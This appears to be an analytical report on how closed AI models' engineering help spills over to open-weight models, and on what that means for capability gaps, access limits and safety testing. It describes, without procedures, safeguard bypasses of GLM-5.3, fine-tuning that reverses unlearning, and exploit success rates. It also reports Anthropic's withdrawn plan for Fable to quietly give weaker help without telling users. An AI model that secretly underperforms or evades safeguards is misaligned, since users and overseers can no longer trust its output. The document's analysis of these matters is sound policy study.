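The run took place on one H100 and went through these stages:

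| Version | Time to decode the test clip | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Original, 32-bit numbers | 14.47 s | 1.00 |
| 16-bit numbers | 8.42 s | 1.72 |
| Recorded kernel launches and a faster convolution | 7.42 s | 1.95 |
| PyTorch's compiler | 6.64 s | 2.18 |
| Caching rewritten so that the compiler can merge more steps | 4.82 s | 3.00 |
| Final | 4.79 s | 3.02 |

Claude could not edit the test that compared each new video with the original. A second agent with no memory of the run then repeated the measurement, got 4.76 seconds, and found no tricks in the code. So the speedup itself looks sound, although HeyGen ran all of these checks.

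The saving in labour is much less certain. Somov says the run had no human in the loop, but people changed the agent's rules partway through. Claude had stalled at 6.64 seconds and was trying compiler options that each gained a fraction of a percent. HeyGen then added a rule that the agent must treat gains below 1% as noise and, after two of them, make a structural change to the part of the program that took the most time. A few experiments later, Claude rewrote the caching. The rule didn't contain the solution, but it was the advice an experienced engineer would have given a junior colleague.

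The comparison also counts experiments instead of hours. Somov doesn't say how long people spent on the 105 experiments, on writing the rules or on watching the run. The published rule file includes lessons from HeyGen's earlier work and a list of known dead ends. If Claude had those lessons during the run, the 105 experiments helped it run fewer experiments of its own.

Much of the threefold speedup came from steps that any competent team would take first, such as using 16-bit numbers and the compiler. The final version was 1.39 times faster than the one that already had both. HeyGen didn't try an open-weight model under the same rules, so the run gives some idea of how much labour an agent saves but doesn't show how much of that saving required Claude. Open models save labour too; one spared Nguyen a weekend of work.

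### New problems and routine ones

The evidence for using closed models is strongest for new and difficult work. Claude Opus 4.8 handled SME2, which GLM-5.3 mostly could not. In Prime Intellect's speedrun tests, Claude Fable 5 came much closer to the human record than the open-weight Kimi K3. But Claude Opus 5 did only about as well as Kimi K3, so the advantage was specific to Fable 5. GPT 5.6 Sol's quick work on ds4 may be another example of a closed model's advantage, but antirez's account doesn't include a comparison with an open model.

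Open models already seem good enough for routine work. Most gains in earlier sections came from applying known techniques to code that nobody had optimized much, and GLM-5.3 does this at least as well as Claude on ordinary processors. Choosing from a known list of settings doesn't need a language model. Search was also nearly as good as Claude at choosing compression recipes, but it did much worse at redesigning a small model by rewriting its code.

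I expect a project started in late 2026 to see little spillover in kernels for established chips and none in engine settings. The spillover is probably larger for unfamiliar hardware and open-ended research, but the evidence in those areas is a handful of kernels and one contest. Projects from early 2026, such as ds4, may have depended more on closed models because the open alternatives were weaker then. Closed models may also need less supervision to reach the same result, but none of these benchmarks measures supervision.

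### A trial that would decide it

A controlled trial could measure each term in the formula. Researchers would collect tasks that involve speeding up a kernel, tuning a server, compressing a model, adding a new model to an engine, or fine-tuning a model for a narrow job. Some tasks should use chips and models that came out after the agents' training ended and have no public expert code.

For each task, developers of similar skill would be randomly assigned to work with the best closed model, with the best open model in the same harness, with a search program, or without AI. Nobody would attempt the same task twice, since they would remember the solution. Everyone would get the same starting code, the same number of hours, and the same budget for computing and model calls, so a cheaper open model could make more attempts, as it could in practice.

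The researchers would fix the agents' instructions in advance and log every minute of human help, which would avoid the main doubt about HeyGen's run. Outsiders would test the finished work for correctness and speed on machines the agents can't reach, and a broken result would count as no gain.

The trial would need a fair number of tasks. Suppose that the difference between the closed and open models varies by 30% from one task to the next, which is only a guess. Detecting an average difference of 10% with 80% power would then take about 70 tasks:

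(2.8 × 0.30 ÷ 0.10)² ≈ 71

Answering this question separately for routine and new work would take about 70 tasks of each kind. Finding 140 suitable tasks might be harder than paying for the agents, because new chips with no expert kernels are rare.

A single developer could run a smaller version at almost no extra cost. In a loop like the one on the W7900, a script could randomly choose an open or a closed model before each iteration and record what each change gained. The model that goes first would tend to find the easy improvements, so the developer should restart from the original code several times. The script would also have to record failed attempts, because a model that succeeds once in 20 tries uses more of the budget per improvement than one that succeeds every other time.

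## What the transfer does to the gap between closed and open models

An open-weight model can improve a lot through a closed model's engineering work and still be just as far behind, because the closed model's developer can apply the same engineering to its own systems. The gap shrinks only if the open-weight model improves more than the closed one.

### Access and performance

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, made this argument about the cost of training. They start from compute efficiency, which relates the money a developer spends on computing to the performance of the resulting model. For an investment of *i* dollars, the performance is

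p = fₐ(fₕ(i))

The function fₕ turns dollars into computing operations and improves as chips get cheaper. The function fₐ turns operations into performance and improves as researchers find better algorithms. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

Better efficiency has an access effect, because a given level of performance costs less and more people can afford it. It also has a performance effect, because a given budget buys a better model. If a capability requires a certain level of performance, the largest investor reaches it first, then a mid-sized company, and eventually a person with a small budget. By then the largest investor has applied the same improvements to a much larger budget and has a better model.

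The lead shrinks on tasks with a performance ceiling. For example, programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a bigger budget can barely improve the results. The lead grows when the largest investors raise their spending faster than everyone else or keep their best algorithms secret, and Pilz and colleagues see both happening.

Their model covers training, while most spillover makes a finished model cheaper to run, but both effects carry over:

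| Gain | Effect for users of open models | What the closed developer can do with the same help |
|---|---|---|
| Faster kernels and settings | The same model runs faster on hardware they own | Speed up its own servers |
| Compression | A larger model fits on the same machine | Serve its customers more cheaply |
| Fine-tuning and skill files | Better answers on chosen tasks | Tune a stronger model for the same tasks |
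| Help with training new models | A better model to download | Run the same experiments on many more chips |

Work on kernels and compression helps open models almost entirely by widening access to them. It may even help open models more than closed ones, because agents gain most on code that experts have optimized least, and a company with a huge computing bill has probably already optimized its own kernels. Fine-tuning and skill files can close the gap on tasks where performance has a ceiling. For example, Qwen3.5-9B's near-perfect score on simulated household chores left little room for any other model to do better.

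Help with training matters most for the general gap, and there the comparison is harsh. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes many open-weight developers as having about a tenth of the computing power of the frontier companies. (Epoch AI is a research institute that tracks AI progress.) Karpathy's agent cut the training time of a small model by 11%, which makes training about 1.12 times faster. Open developers would need about 20 independent gains of that size to make up a tenfold difference:

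ln 10 ÷ ln 1.12 ≈ 20

They would also have to keep all 20 from the frontier companies. Epoch AI makes the same point about copied research, arguing that a trick that helps both sides equally leaves a tenfold compute gap unchanged. It considers distillation the strongest route for the poorer developers and guesses that it narrows the compute gap severalfold without closing it.

### How far open models lag

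Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models lagged the frontier by an average of four months from January to May 2026. It combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day, it takes the best open-weight model so far and finds the last date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better.

The four-month figure depends on the word "significantly". The scores have wide error margins, and Epoch counts an open model as having caught up if it scores higher in at least 5% of resampled versions of the data. If the open model has to have the higher score outright, the lag is six months. For example, Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6. That is between the scores of two closed models, GPT-5 (150.0, released eight months earlier) and Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, released five months earlier).

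Between January 2023 and October 2025, open models lagged closed models by an average of three months. By this measure, open models have fallen slightly further behind since coding agents became common.

Most other recent measurements give longer lags. They come from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), from *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), and from later tests that Epoch AI summarizes in *Open-weight models*.

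| Measured by | Test | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Index of many benchmarks | 4 (6 by the stricter rule) |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks, two of them held out from the public | About 8 |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on cybersecurity | 4–7 |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly | About 7 |
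| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 on a cybersecurity index | 6–7 |

Much of the spread in estimates of the gap comes from the choice of benchmark. V4 Pro was about level with closed models released two months earlier on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, and eight months earlier in CAISI's tests. On three mathematics competitions, V4 Pro scored 96% to 97% and GPT-5.5 scored 96% to 100%, but scores this close to the maximum cannot show a large gap. On PortBench, a private test of rewriting programs in another language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Of these tests, PortBench most closely resembles the engineering work that produces spillover.

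*How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, similarly finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It warns that private tests can exaggerate the gap, because testers often use open models hosted by outside companies that may run them badly. CAISI ran V4 Pro itself on cloud chips and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores, so that problem is unlikely to explain the eight-month gap it found.

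The lag also depends on when someone measures it. AISI's figure of four to seven months is shorter than the six to ten months it found for models released from January to September 2025. But the closed models that GLM-5.2 caught up with came out in November and February, before two other closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made unusually large jumps on AISI's cybersecurity tests in April. AISI doesn't claim that open models will repeat those jumps as quickly.

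The gap between Moonshot's Kimi K3 and the best closed models depends on what is measured. In July, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 had beaten Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding (building websites and other user interfaces). A week after K3's release, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found its cyber capabilities well below the closed frontier. K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated network attack, compared with 28.5 for the best US models. It produced no complete exploits in 41 attempts, while those models averaged 20 complete exploits.

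A lag of a few months can also mean a large difference in ability. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that GLM-5.2 scored 51 in June on an index from the company Artificial Analysis, matching a closed model released 3.4 months earlier. By then the best closed model had reached 60.

### The best model for a 128 GB laptop

Progress on personal computers looks much more dramatic. Hugging Face's *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026), an article by a member of its community, follows the best open-weight model that fits on a MacBook Pro with 128 GB of memory and produces at least 5 tokens per second. The scores are from the Artificial Analysis index, all in the same version:

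| Date | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Llama 3 70B | 10 |
| October 2024 | Qwen 2.5 72B | 16 |
| March 2025 | Llama 3.3 70B | 14 |
| October 2025 | gpt-oss-120B | 33 |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 47 |

By the article's own rule, Qwen 2.5 should have kept first place in March 2025. The article also calls the rise from 10 to 47 a doubling of intelligence every 10.7 months, but a score of 40 on this index doesn't represent twice as much intelligence as a score of 20. The article still shows that the same amount of laptop memory now holds a far better model.

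V4 Flash fits on the laptop only because of antirez's 2-bit compression. The next best model was Qwen3.6 27B, which scores 46, takes up 15 GB with ordinary 4-bit compression, and needs no special engine. The newest MacBook Pro's memory delivers 614 GB/s, which limits its decode speed to about 40 tokens per second. The model would still qualify if llama.cpp ran it at an eighth of that speed.

So special compression and software account for at most one of the 37 points. Even that point is doubtful, because the scores come from uncompressed models running on servers. Hugging Face estimates that 4-bit compression lowers scores by 1 to 3 points and that V4 Flash's 2-bit version loses slightly more, so Qwen3.6 might well be ahead on a laptop.

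The article attributes the rise to mixture-of-experts designs, compression in general, and better training of small models for reasoning. Closed models may have contributed to that training, but how much is unknown. The one-point limit applies only to what people did after the weights were public.

That work had more effect on timing. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year. This lag is longer than the general one, partly because the best open-weight models are often too big for home computers. DeepSeek released V4 Flash on April 24, and a version for laptops was available by the time the Hugging Face article appeared on May 11. When the strongest open model is too big for a laptop, compression and a specialized engine can get it running on one sooner, but they can't give the laptop a model better than the strongest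 open one.

### Converting a speedup into time

Another way to judge a speedup is to ask how long its user would otherwise have waited for prices to fall by as much. Suppose the price of a fixed capability falls by a factor of *r* each year. After *t* years it has fallen by a factor of rᵗ. A speedup of *k* cuts the cost by the same amount when rᵗ = k, so

t = ln k ÷ ln r

If prices fall by a factor of 5 each year, a 1.5-times speedup is equivalent to 3 months of price decline. If they fall by a factor of 10, it is equivalent to 2.1 months.

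| Speedup | Price falls 5× a year | Price falls 10× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 11 days | 8 days |
| 1.2 | 1.4 months | 1.0 month |
| 1.5 | 3.0 months | 2.1 months |
| 3 | 8.2 months | 5.7 months |

The speedup in the first row is typical of what agent-written kernels achieved for llama.cpp's decoding on an Arm server. Because the number of months depends on the logarithm of the speedup, two successive 1.5x speedups, which multiply to 2.25x, are equal to twice as many months as one.

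How many months a speedup is worth depends on how fast training costs are assumed to fall. Pilz and colleagues give two examples, training on ImageNet and a model that matched GPT-3 for a tenth of the price after two years. Those prices fell by a factor of three to four each year, so a 1.5-times speedup would be worth about four months. The price trend already includes gains from faster kernels, so adding those speedups to it would count them twice. Someone who owns the laptop mostly saves waiting time, since the machine costs the same either way.

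These months measure cheaper access, so they can't be subtracted from Epoch's four-month lag, which is the time between a closed model first reaching a score and an open model matching it. An open model that scores 150 at 20 tokens per second still scores 150 at 30. CAISI and AISI limit how many tokens a model may use, not how long it takes, so a faster engine wouldn't change their results either.

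Cheaper access can turn into better results when a user can try many times and recognize success. Kimi K3 completed the simulated network attack in one of ten attempts, and the two best closed models did so in six and seven of ten. If K3's true rate is one in ten and its attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − 0.9ⁿ

Twelve attempts would give about 72%, roughly what the best closed model achieves in one. Open models are often cheap enough for this. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28 per task and Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, at advertised prices. But repetition doesn't help with problems a model can't solve at all, and K3's failure to produce a complete exploit in 41 tries suggests that there are some it can't solve.

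### When the gap narrows, holds or widens

Speed and price aside, the general gap depends on how fast each side trains better models. A simple model gives each side its own rate of progress, multiplied by the help it gets from the best AI it can use:

closed progress = c × h(closed)

open progress = o × h(open)

Here *c* and *o* are the rates in index points per year without AI help, and a value of 1.2 for *h* means that AI makes a developer's progress 20% faster. The gap narrows if

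o ÷ c > h(closed) ÷ h(open)

The gap stays the same if the two sides are equal and widens if the right side is larger. Spillover raises h(open), which always helps open models but may only slow the widening.

The open side's own rate probably rises as it falls further behind, because there is more to copy and distil. This can be written as o = a + m × G, where *G* is the gap. The gap then settles where the two sides make equal progress:

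G = [ c × h(closed) ÷ h(open) − a ] ÷ m

Take some invented numbers. Let *c* be 12 points a year, *a* be 8 and *m* be 0.5, so that without any AI help the gap would settle at 8 points, or eight months. Now let closed developers get a boost of 1.3 from their own unreleased models, which raises their progress to 15.6 points a year. The outcome depends on what the open developers can use:

| Best AI that open developers use | Boost | Gap settles at | Lag in months |
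|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models | 1.1 | 12.4 points | 9.5 |
| Released closed models | 1.2 | 10.0 points | 7.7 |
| AI as good as the closed developers' own | 1.3 | 8.0 points | 6.2 |

Access to released closed models reduces the gap from 12.4 points to 10, which is still wider than the 8 points it would have been if nobody had used AI. The lag in months is slightly shorter than before, 7.7 instead of 8, because closed models now gain the same number of points in less time. The lag in months can therefore fall while the difference in ability grows.

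The difference between the first two rows may be smaller than shown. GLM-5.3 already does as well as Claude on ordinary kernels, so the boost from open models alone may be nearly as large. If so, taking closed models away from open-weight developers would change little.

The model's main simplification is that it treats each boost as fixed. If the boost grows with the ability of the AI that provides it, a lead becomes self-reinforcing, and the gap stabilizes only if copying gets easier fast enough to compensate.

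### What closed developers do with unreleased models

The assumption that closed developers get more help than anyone else is plausible because they have each new model first. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release. It also considers the possibility that Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February 2026, which would be 114 days before it released Fable. During those roughly four to seven months, a developer can use the new model in its own research while most outsiders still use the previous one.

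Epoch AI acknowledges that unreleased models also make the measured lag too short, because its index covers only models with enough public scores. Open-weight models have a delay before release too, so a correction should add only the difference between the closed and open delays to the measured lag.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) says Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. In September, Anthropic said Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make those ratings, and it has a commercial interest in a high number.

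Neither figure measures how much faster the work gets done. If Claude's 26% took no time and the rest took as long as before, the work would go 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). The real gain could be smaller, because people still supervise that 26% and experiments still need chips, or larger, if Claude also speeds up the work that people lead. In April, Epoch AI judged that such gains were perhaps noticeable but not decisive, and expected that to change within a few years.

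A closed developer can also run more copies of the model and test more of the ideas they produce. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu, two Chinese developers of open-weight models, combined. Even if both sides had the same agent, the richer one could afford more searches like Prime Intellect's. Pilz and colleagues raised this possibility in 2023, in a footnote about leading companies deploying automated researchers.

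### Forecasts and what would settle them

Cloutier and colleagues, who write for the research firm SemiAnalysis, make the best-documented case that the gap is narrowing. They divide the history of language models into eras and measure how long open models took to match the closed model that began each one. In the reasoning era, open models took 8.5 months, from OpenAI's o1-preview to a new version of DeepSeek-R1. In the current era of coding agents, they took 4.8 months counting from Claude Opus 4.5, or 6 months counting from GPT-5.2. Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the time halves with each era.

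That trend has only three points, and 6 is not half of 8.5. It also measures how long open models take to match the first model of an era, while closed models keep improving. Cloutier and colleagues still prefer Fable 5 for their daily work, even though Kimi K3 scores higher on their combined benchmarks. They more convincingly describe the gap as a cycle in which a closed developer jumps ahead with a new method, others work out the method, and the gap shrinks until the next jump.

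In *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, Jamie Dborin, a founder of the company Doubleword, forecasts when open models will catch up with closed ones. He measures the lag by how long ago the best closed models performed as well as the best open model does now. For his forecast to be right, the lag must fall to zero within months, but it was still six to seven months in two areas in Epoch's tests from September and October.

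Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, predicts in *ImportAI 449* that within two years AI systems will be able to take an objective, find an open-weight model and improve it for that task on their own. Many people would then have a small model that does one job as well as the best closed model, and this could happen even if the gap in general capability stayed the same.

Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, expects open models to be in "perpetual catch-up" because closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible. But it expects open models to stay close in coding, where public code is plentiful and programs can check the answers. If so, open models will also remain good at engineering, and their developers will depend less on closed models for it.

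Epoch AI, however, thinks the gap is unlikely to narrow much in the next two to three years. US companies are building data centres at enormous cost, while export controls and a shortage of domestic chips hold back the Chinese companies that publish most of the strong open models. Tang Jie, the head of Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, has said that the gap between US and Chinese AI may be widening. His statement is some evidence of this, since a company head has little reason to understate his own side's progress.

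The growth model suggests what to watch:

| Indicator | Sign of narrowing | Sign of widening |
|---|---|---|
| Lag on private benchmarks | Falls in both points and months | Falls in months while the gap in points grows |
| Time from the end of training to release | Closed developers release sooner | They keep their best models longer, or for selected customers |
| Computing budgets | The difference drops well below tenfold | It grows |
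| Agents on unfamiliar engineering problems, in the same harness | Open models match closed ones on new chips | Closed models keep the lead that Claude had on SME2 |
| Release policy | The strongest open developers keep publishing weights | They close their best models |

The evidence up to October 2026 better fits a lag that fluctuates between about four and eight months than one that falls steadily. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives the same range from outside data. If internal use of new models widened the gap, this would be hard to see at first, because companies would be using the models before anyone else could test them. Even when a model finished training is often unknown, and Cloutier and colleagues had to assume a date for Mythos. If closed developers published those dates and how much AI speeds up their research, outsiders could estimate h(closed) directly instead of waiting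 for the next release.

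## What it means for access limits and safety testing

A developer can test an open-weight model only as it exists on the day of release. Afterwards, anyone can fine-tune it, compress it, write a faster engine for it or put it in a better harness, and a coding agent can do much of that work. A closed model's developer can respond to a problem by adding a filter or shutting down an account, but an open model's developer can't change the copies people have already downloaded. For that reason, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) strongly emphasizes what happens before release.

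### Gains in ability and gains in access

Fine-tuning, skill files and better harnesses can change what a model is able to do. Faster kernels, better settings and compression mostly change how many people can run it, and how often. A rough formula shows why the difference matters:

expected harmful successes = N × a × s

*N* is the number of people who can run the model, *a* is the average number of harmful attempts per person, and *s* is the chance that an attempt succeeds. Gains in ability raise *s*, while gains in access raise *N* and *a*.

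If a model can't do a task at all, *s* is zero and a faster engine makes no difference. This matters most for the most serious risks, such as help with a new biological weapon. A group with the laboratory and staff to make one could probably rent servers anyway, so a version that runs on a laptop adds little. Fine-tuning that gave the model the missing ability would matter far more. For much fraud and harassment, however, existing models are already good enough, so the total harm depends mainly on how many people use them and how cheaply.

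Hacking falls in between, because repeated attempts can make up for a low success rate. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of success and a computer can make 50 attempts in a night. The chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. An engine that runs 1.5 times as fast allows 75 attempts and raises the chance to 53%, although the model is no better at hacking than before. (These numbers are invented.)

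Someone who rents access to a large open model deals with a hosting company, which can keep records and refuse service. Compression and a special engine can fit the model onto a laptop, as ds4 did for DeepSeek V4 Flash, so that people can run it at home without a host.

### Testing a model as others might modify it

Tse and colleagues argue that developers should assess the whole range of modified versions others might make of a model, because ordinary tests show only a lower limit on what those versions could do. They consider testing after hostile fine-tuning necessary before release. They also want developers to check whether safeguards survive compression, merging with other models and direct edits to the weights, and they report that current safeguards typically don't.

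OpenAI ran this kind of test before it released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. It used reinforcement learning with web browsing for biology, and capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model has to break into a practice system, for cybersecurity. After this training, gpt-oss was still less capable than OpenAI's closed model o3, which OpenAI rated below its "High" risk level in both areas. The trained gpt-oss may have been slightly more capable in biology than other open models. OpenAI says these findings contributed to its decision to release the model.

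*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* reports that gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on a test of practical laboratory knowledge relevant to biological risk. Open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well. Their similar scores support the argument that releasing gpt-oss added little risk, but small increases in risk can still accumulate over many releases.

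OpenAI's specialists probably drew more capability out of gpt-oss than most attackers could have in 2025. Coding agents are making some of that skill cheaper. In *Athanor*, for example, agents matched Qwen's official post-training of a small model for about $12,000. So spillover lets more people reach the worst case OpenAI measured.

The worst case can also get worse as harnesses and training methods improve. On KernelShift, changing only the harness raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's score on llama.cpp's kernels by more than half. A safety test that used the weaker harness would have understated the score the model could reach by more than a third.

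Developers have tried to remove dangerous knowledge from a model's weights, a method called unlearning. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) says that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can reverse it, and calls such protections for open models immature.

In September 2026, Anthropic published *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), its own test of the open-weight model that did so well on KernelShift. Anthropic found that GLM-5.3 can build working exploits without human help, and that simple techniques bypassed the model's safeguards in most of its simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Claude with its safeguards on. Anthropic competes with GLM's developer, but less than two weeks earlier CAISI, the US government's testing centre, had found GLM-5.3 to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model. The comparison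 of safeguards is less informative, because part of Claude's protection is software on Anthropic's servers that screens each request, and nobody can enforce that screening on a model that runs on the user's own machine.

These tests measure a model at one point in time. Released weights can't be recalled, but retesting the model later could warn defenders and inform decisions about the next release. Retesting would make sense when a much better harness appears, when somebody publishes a fine-tuned version that clearly beats the original, or when a compressed version first fits on an ordinary computer. The compressed version needs its own test because compression may have reduced its ability, its tendency to refuse, or both.

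### What closed developers can withhold

Closed developers restrict this kind of work first of all through contracts. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* forbid customers to use Claude "to build a competing product or service, including to train competing AI models" without Anthropic's approval. OpenAI's business terms forbid using its models' output to develop "any artificial intelligence models that compete with our products and services", and its consumer terms forbid using output "to develop models that compete with OpenAI."

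An inference engine isn't a model, so a faster kernel for llama.cpp seems to fall outside OpenAI's ban. Anthropic's wording is broader, and an engine that lets people do without Claude might count as a competing product. Anthropic apparently doesn't read its terms that way, since it offers the Hugging Face plugin for training open models on its own site.

Anthropic also limits its service to certain countries and regions, and customers must cooperate with requests to verify their identity or explain how they use Claude. It can suspend a customer whom it reasonably believes to be breaking the rules, but suspension only stops future help. Customers who follow the terms own what Claude writes for them, and people who download a published kernel may never have agreed to the terms. The terms forbid helping someone else compete with Anthropic, but it would be hard to argue that this covers everyone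 who posts code in public.

A developer can also keep its strongest model from most customers. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have the same weights, but at launch only vetted partners could use Mythos 5. The public can use Fable 5, which has classifiers that check requests for forbidden subjects, including the development of frontier language models. Anthropic says it worries about speeding up developers who may build equally risky systems without equal safeguards, though it is unsure how severe that risk is. It also says that if it only banned this use in its terms, the ban would restrain only the developers who obeyed it.

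At first, Anthropic planned to hide this limit. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the original system card, which said that Claude would become less effective at such requests without telling the user. Researchers objected strongly. According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, critics feared that the hidden limit would interfere with academic research and make benchmark results unreliable. Someone comparing closed and open models on kernels, for example, couldn't have known whether a slow kernel reflected Claude's ability or a hidden restriction.

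Anthropic reversed the decision within days, saying "We made the wrong tradeoff" in a statement reproduced in Willison's (2026) *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. Fable now notifies users when it passes a blocked request to a less capable Opus model. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* describes the current restriction as narrow. It covers work such as designing AI chips, building systems that spread training across many machines, and "kernel development for certain non-standard chips".

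Anthropic doesn't say there which chips are non-standard. A spokesperson quoted in *AI safety controls become transparent* linked the safeguards to the American lead in advanced chips and highly optimized software, so Chinese AI chips are a plausible guess. The safeguards evidently aren't aimed at ordinary processors, since Huang and colleagues had Claude Fable 5.1 write kernels for llama.cpp on an Arm server chip.

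Governments can restrict access too. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to Fable or Mythos, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). DW reports that the department lifted the order about three weeks later. OpenAI had meanwhile been asked to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

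### Why the forbidden work is hard to recognize

A request for a closed model to make a matrix multiplication faster on an Nvidia H100 could come from a student running an open model, a company trying to cut its bills, or a rival laboratory about to train its next model. The code could be the same in all three cases. The closed model's developer could look for other clues, such as software that coordinates thousands of chips, but a careful rival can remove those clues or ask for the code one small piece at a time.

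Many companies also train models without competing with Anthropic or OpenAI. Jonathon Ready, the developer whose post drew attention to the hidden limit, trained his own models to rank and recommend results in a small travel app. He objected that Anthropic gave examples of frontier development but no clear boundary, while software companies now routinely use techniques that once belonged to AI laboratories.

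Even an accurate classifier can be wrong about most of the sessions it flags when violations are rare. In another invented example, 100 of 100,000 performance engineering sessions belong to forbidden projects. If the classifier catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, it flags 90 forbidden sessions and 999 ordinary ones, so only about 8% of the flagged sessions are real violations. Anthropic says frontier development is among its categories with the lowest false alarm rates. Anthropic also checks files and search results that Claude reads, so a harmless question can trigger a block if the project around it looks suspicious.

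Blocking a request achieves less when another model or program can do the same job. GLM-5.3 already writes ordinary processor kernels as well as Claude, and plain search programs beat closed agents at choosing engine settings. Restricting help there would inconvenience customers and do little to stop a determined rival. Anthropic's list covers harder work, where closed models are more likely to have a lead, so it makes more sense than a general ban on optimizing open models.

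Even there, the benefit may be modest, because a blocked user still gets help from Opus. In Prime Intellect's speedrun tests, Fable 5 was well ahead, but Opus 5 did only about as well as the open-weight Kimi K3. If the difference is similar for the work Anthropic blocks, a blocked user loses Fable's advantage but still gets about as much help as the best open model provides. The benefit would then last until open models catch up with Fable, and catching up has recently taken months rather than years.

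### What users gain

The engineering that worries safety testers also benefits most other people. Faster inference engines and better compression let people run a good model on a computer they already own, without paying per request. They also help protect privacy. A clinic can summarize patient records without sending them to another company, but only if the model fits on its machines and answers fast enough. Misuse is harder to detect for the same reason, because no outside company sees the requests.

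Users of a local model don't depend on a provider's decisions either. The American order in June shows how quickly a closed model can become unavailable for reasons unrelated to its customers. Hindustan Times' *Don’t close the doors on open-weight AI* makes this a central argument for open models, since a country that rents all its AI from abroad could lose it overnight.

Researchers can inspect and modify an open model's weights, and can repeat an experiment later on exactly the same model. Techniques developed on open models often end up in closed ones, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*. Restricting open work could therefore deprive closed developers of some techniques too.

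More capable open models put pressure on prices and give small companies something to build on. In an MIT Technology Review article summarized in *Media Monitor* (2026), Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute says the clearest reason to support open models is to prevent a few organizations from concentrating power.

### The dispute over limits

In July 2026, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and many other companies signed a letter against banning open-weight models. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports more than 70 signatories, while Hindustan Times reports nearly 150. The companies acknowledge that open models carry risks, but argue that openness lets more people find and fix flaws, and that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use.

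Anthropic responds by giving defenders its strongest models first. Fasano and colleagues say that trusted partners used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had anything comparable. But this helps only the defenders Anthropic selects. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face tried to investigate with closed models, but their safeguards misclassified its work as an attack, so it used open models instead, CBS News reports. Anthropic lets defenders apply for fewer restrictions, but a company under attack may not have time to do so.

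Few people openly argue for a complete ban on open-weight models. Amodei (2026), in *Our position on open-weights models*, says Anthropic has never wanted one, and calls open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He mainly fears that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States, whether or not it publishes the weights. Hindustan Times objects that the measures he prefers, including chip controls and mandatory safety tests, favour companies that already have the most computing power. It is just as sceptical of the other side, noting that Nvidia sells more chips if many companies build models, and that OpenAI signed a letter defending distillation after accusing DeepSeek of distilling its models.

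Amodei's exception for dangerous capabilities could cover most strong models. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, published in August, says the industry expected open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. By the end of September, Anthropic said GLM-5.3 already had them. The essay also reports that most AI safety organizations have stayed neutral on open weights. Its author doubts that open release can continue forever but sees no need to ban it immediately, partly because closed models stay ahead.

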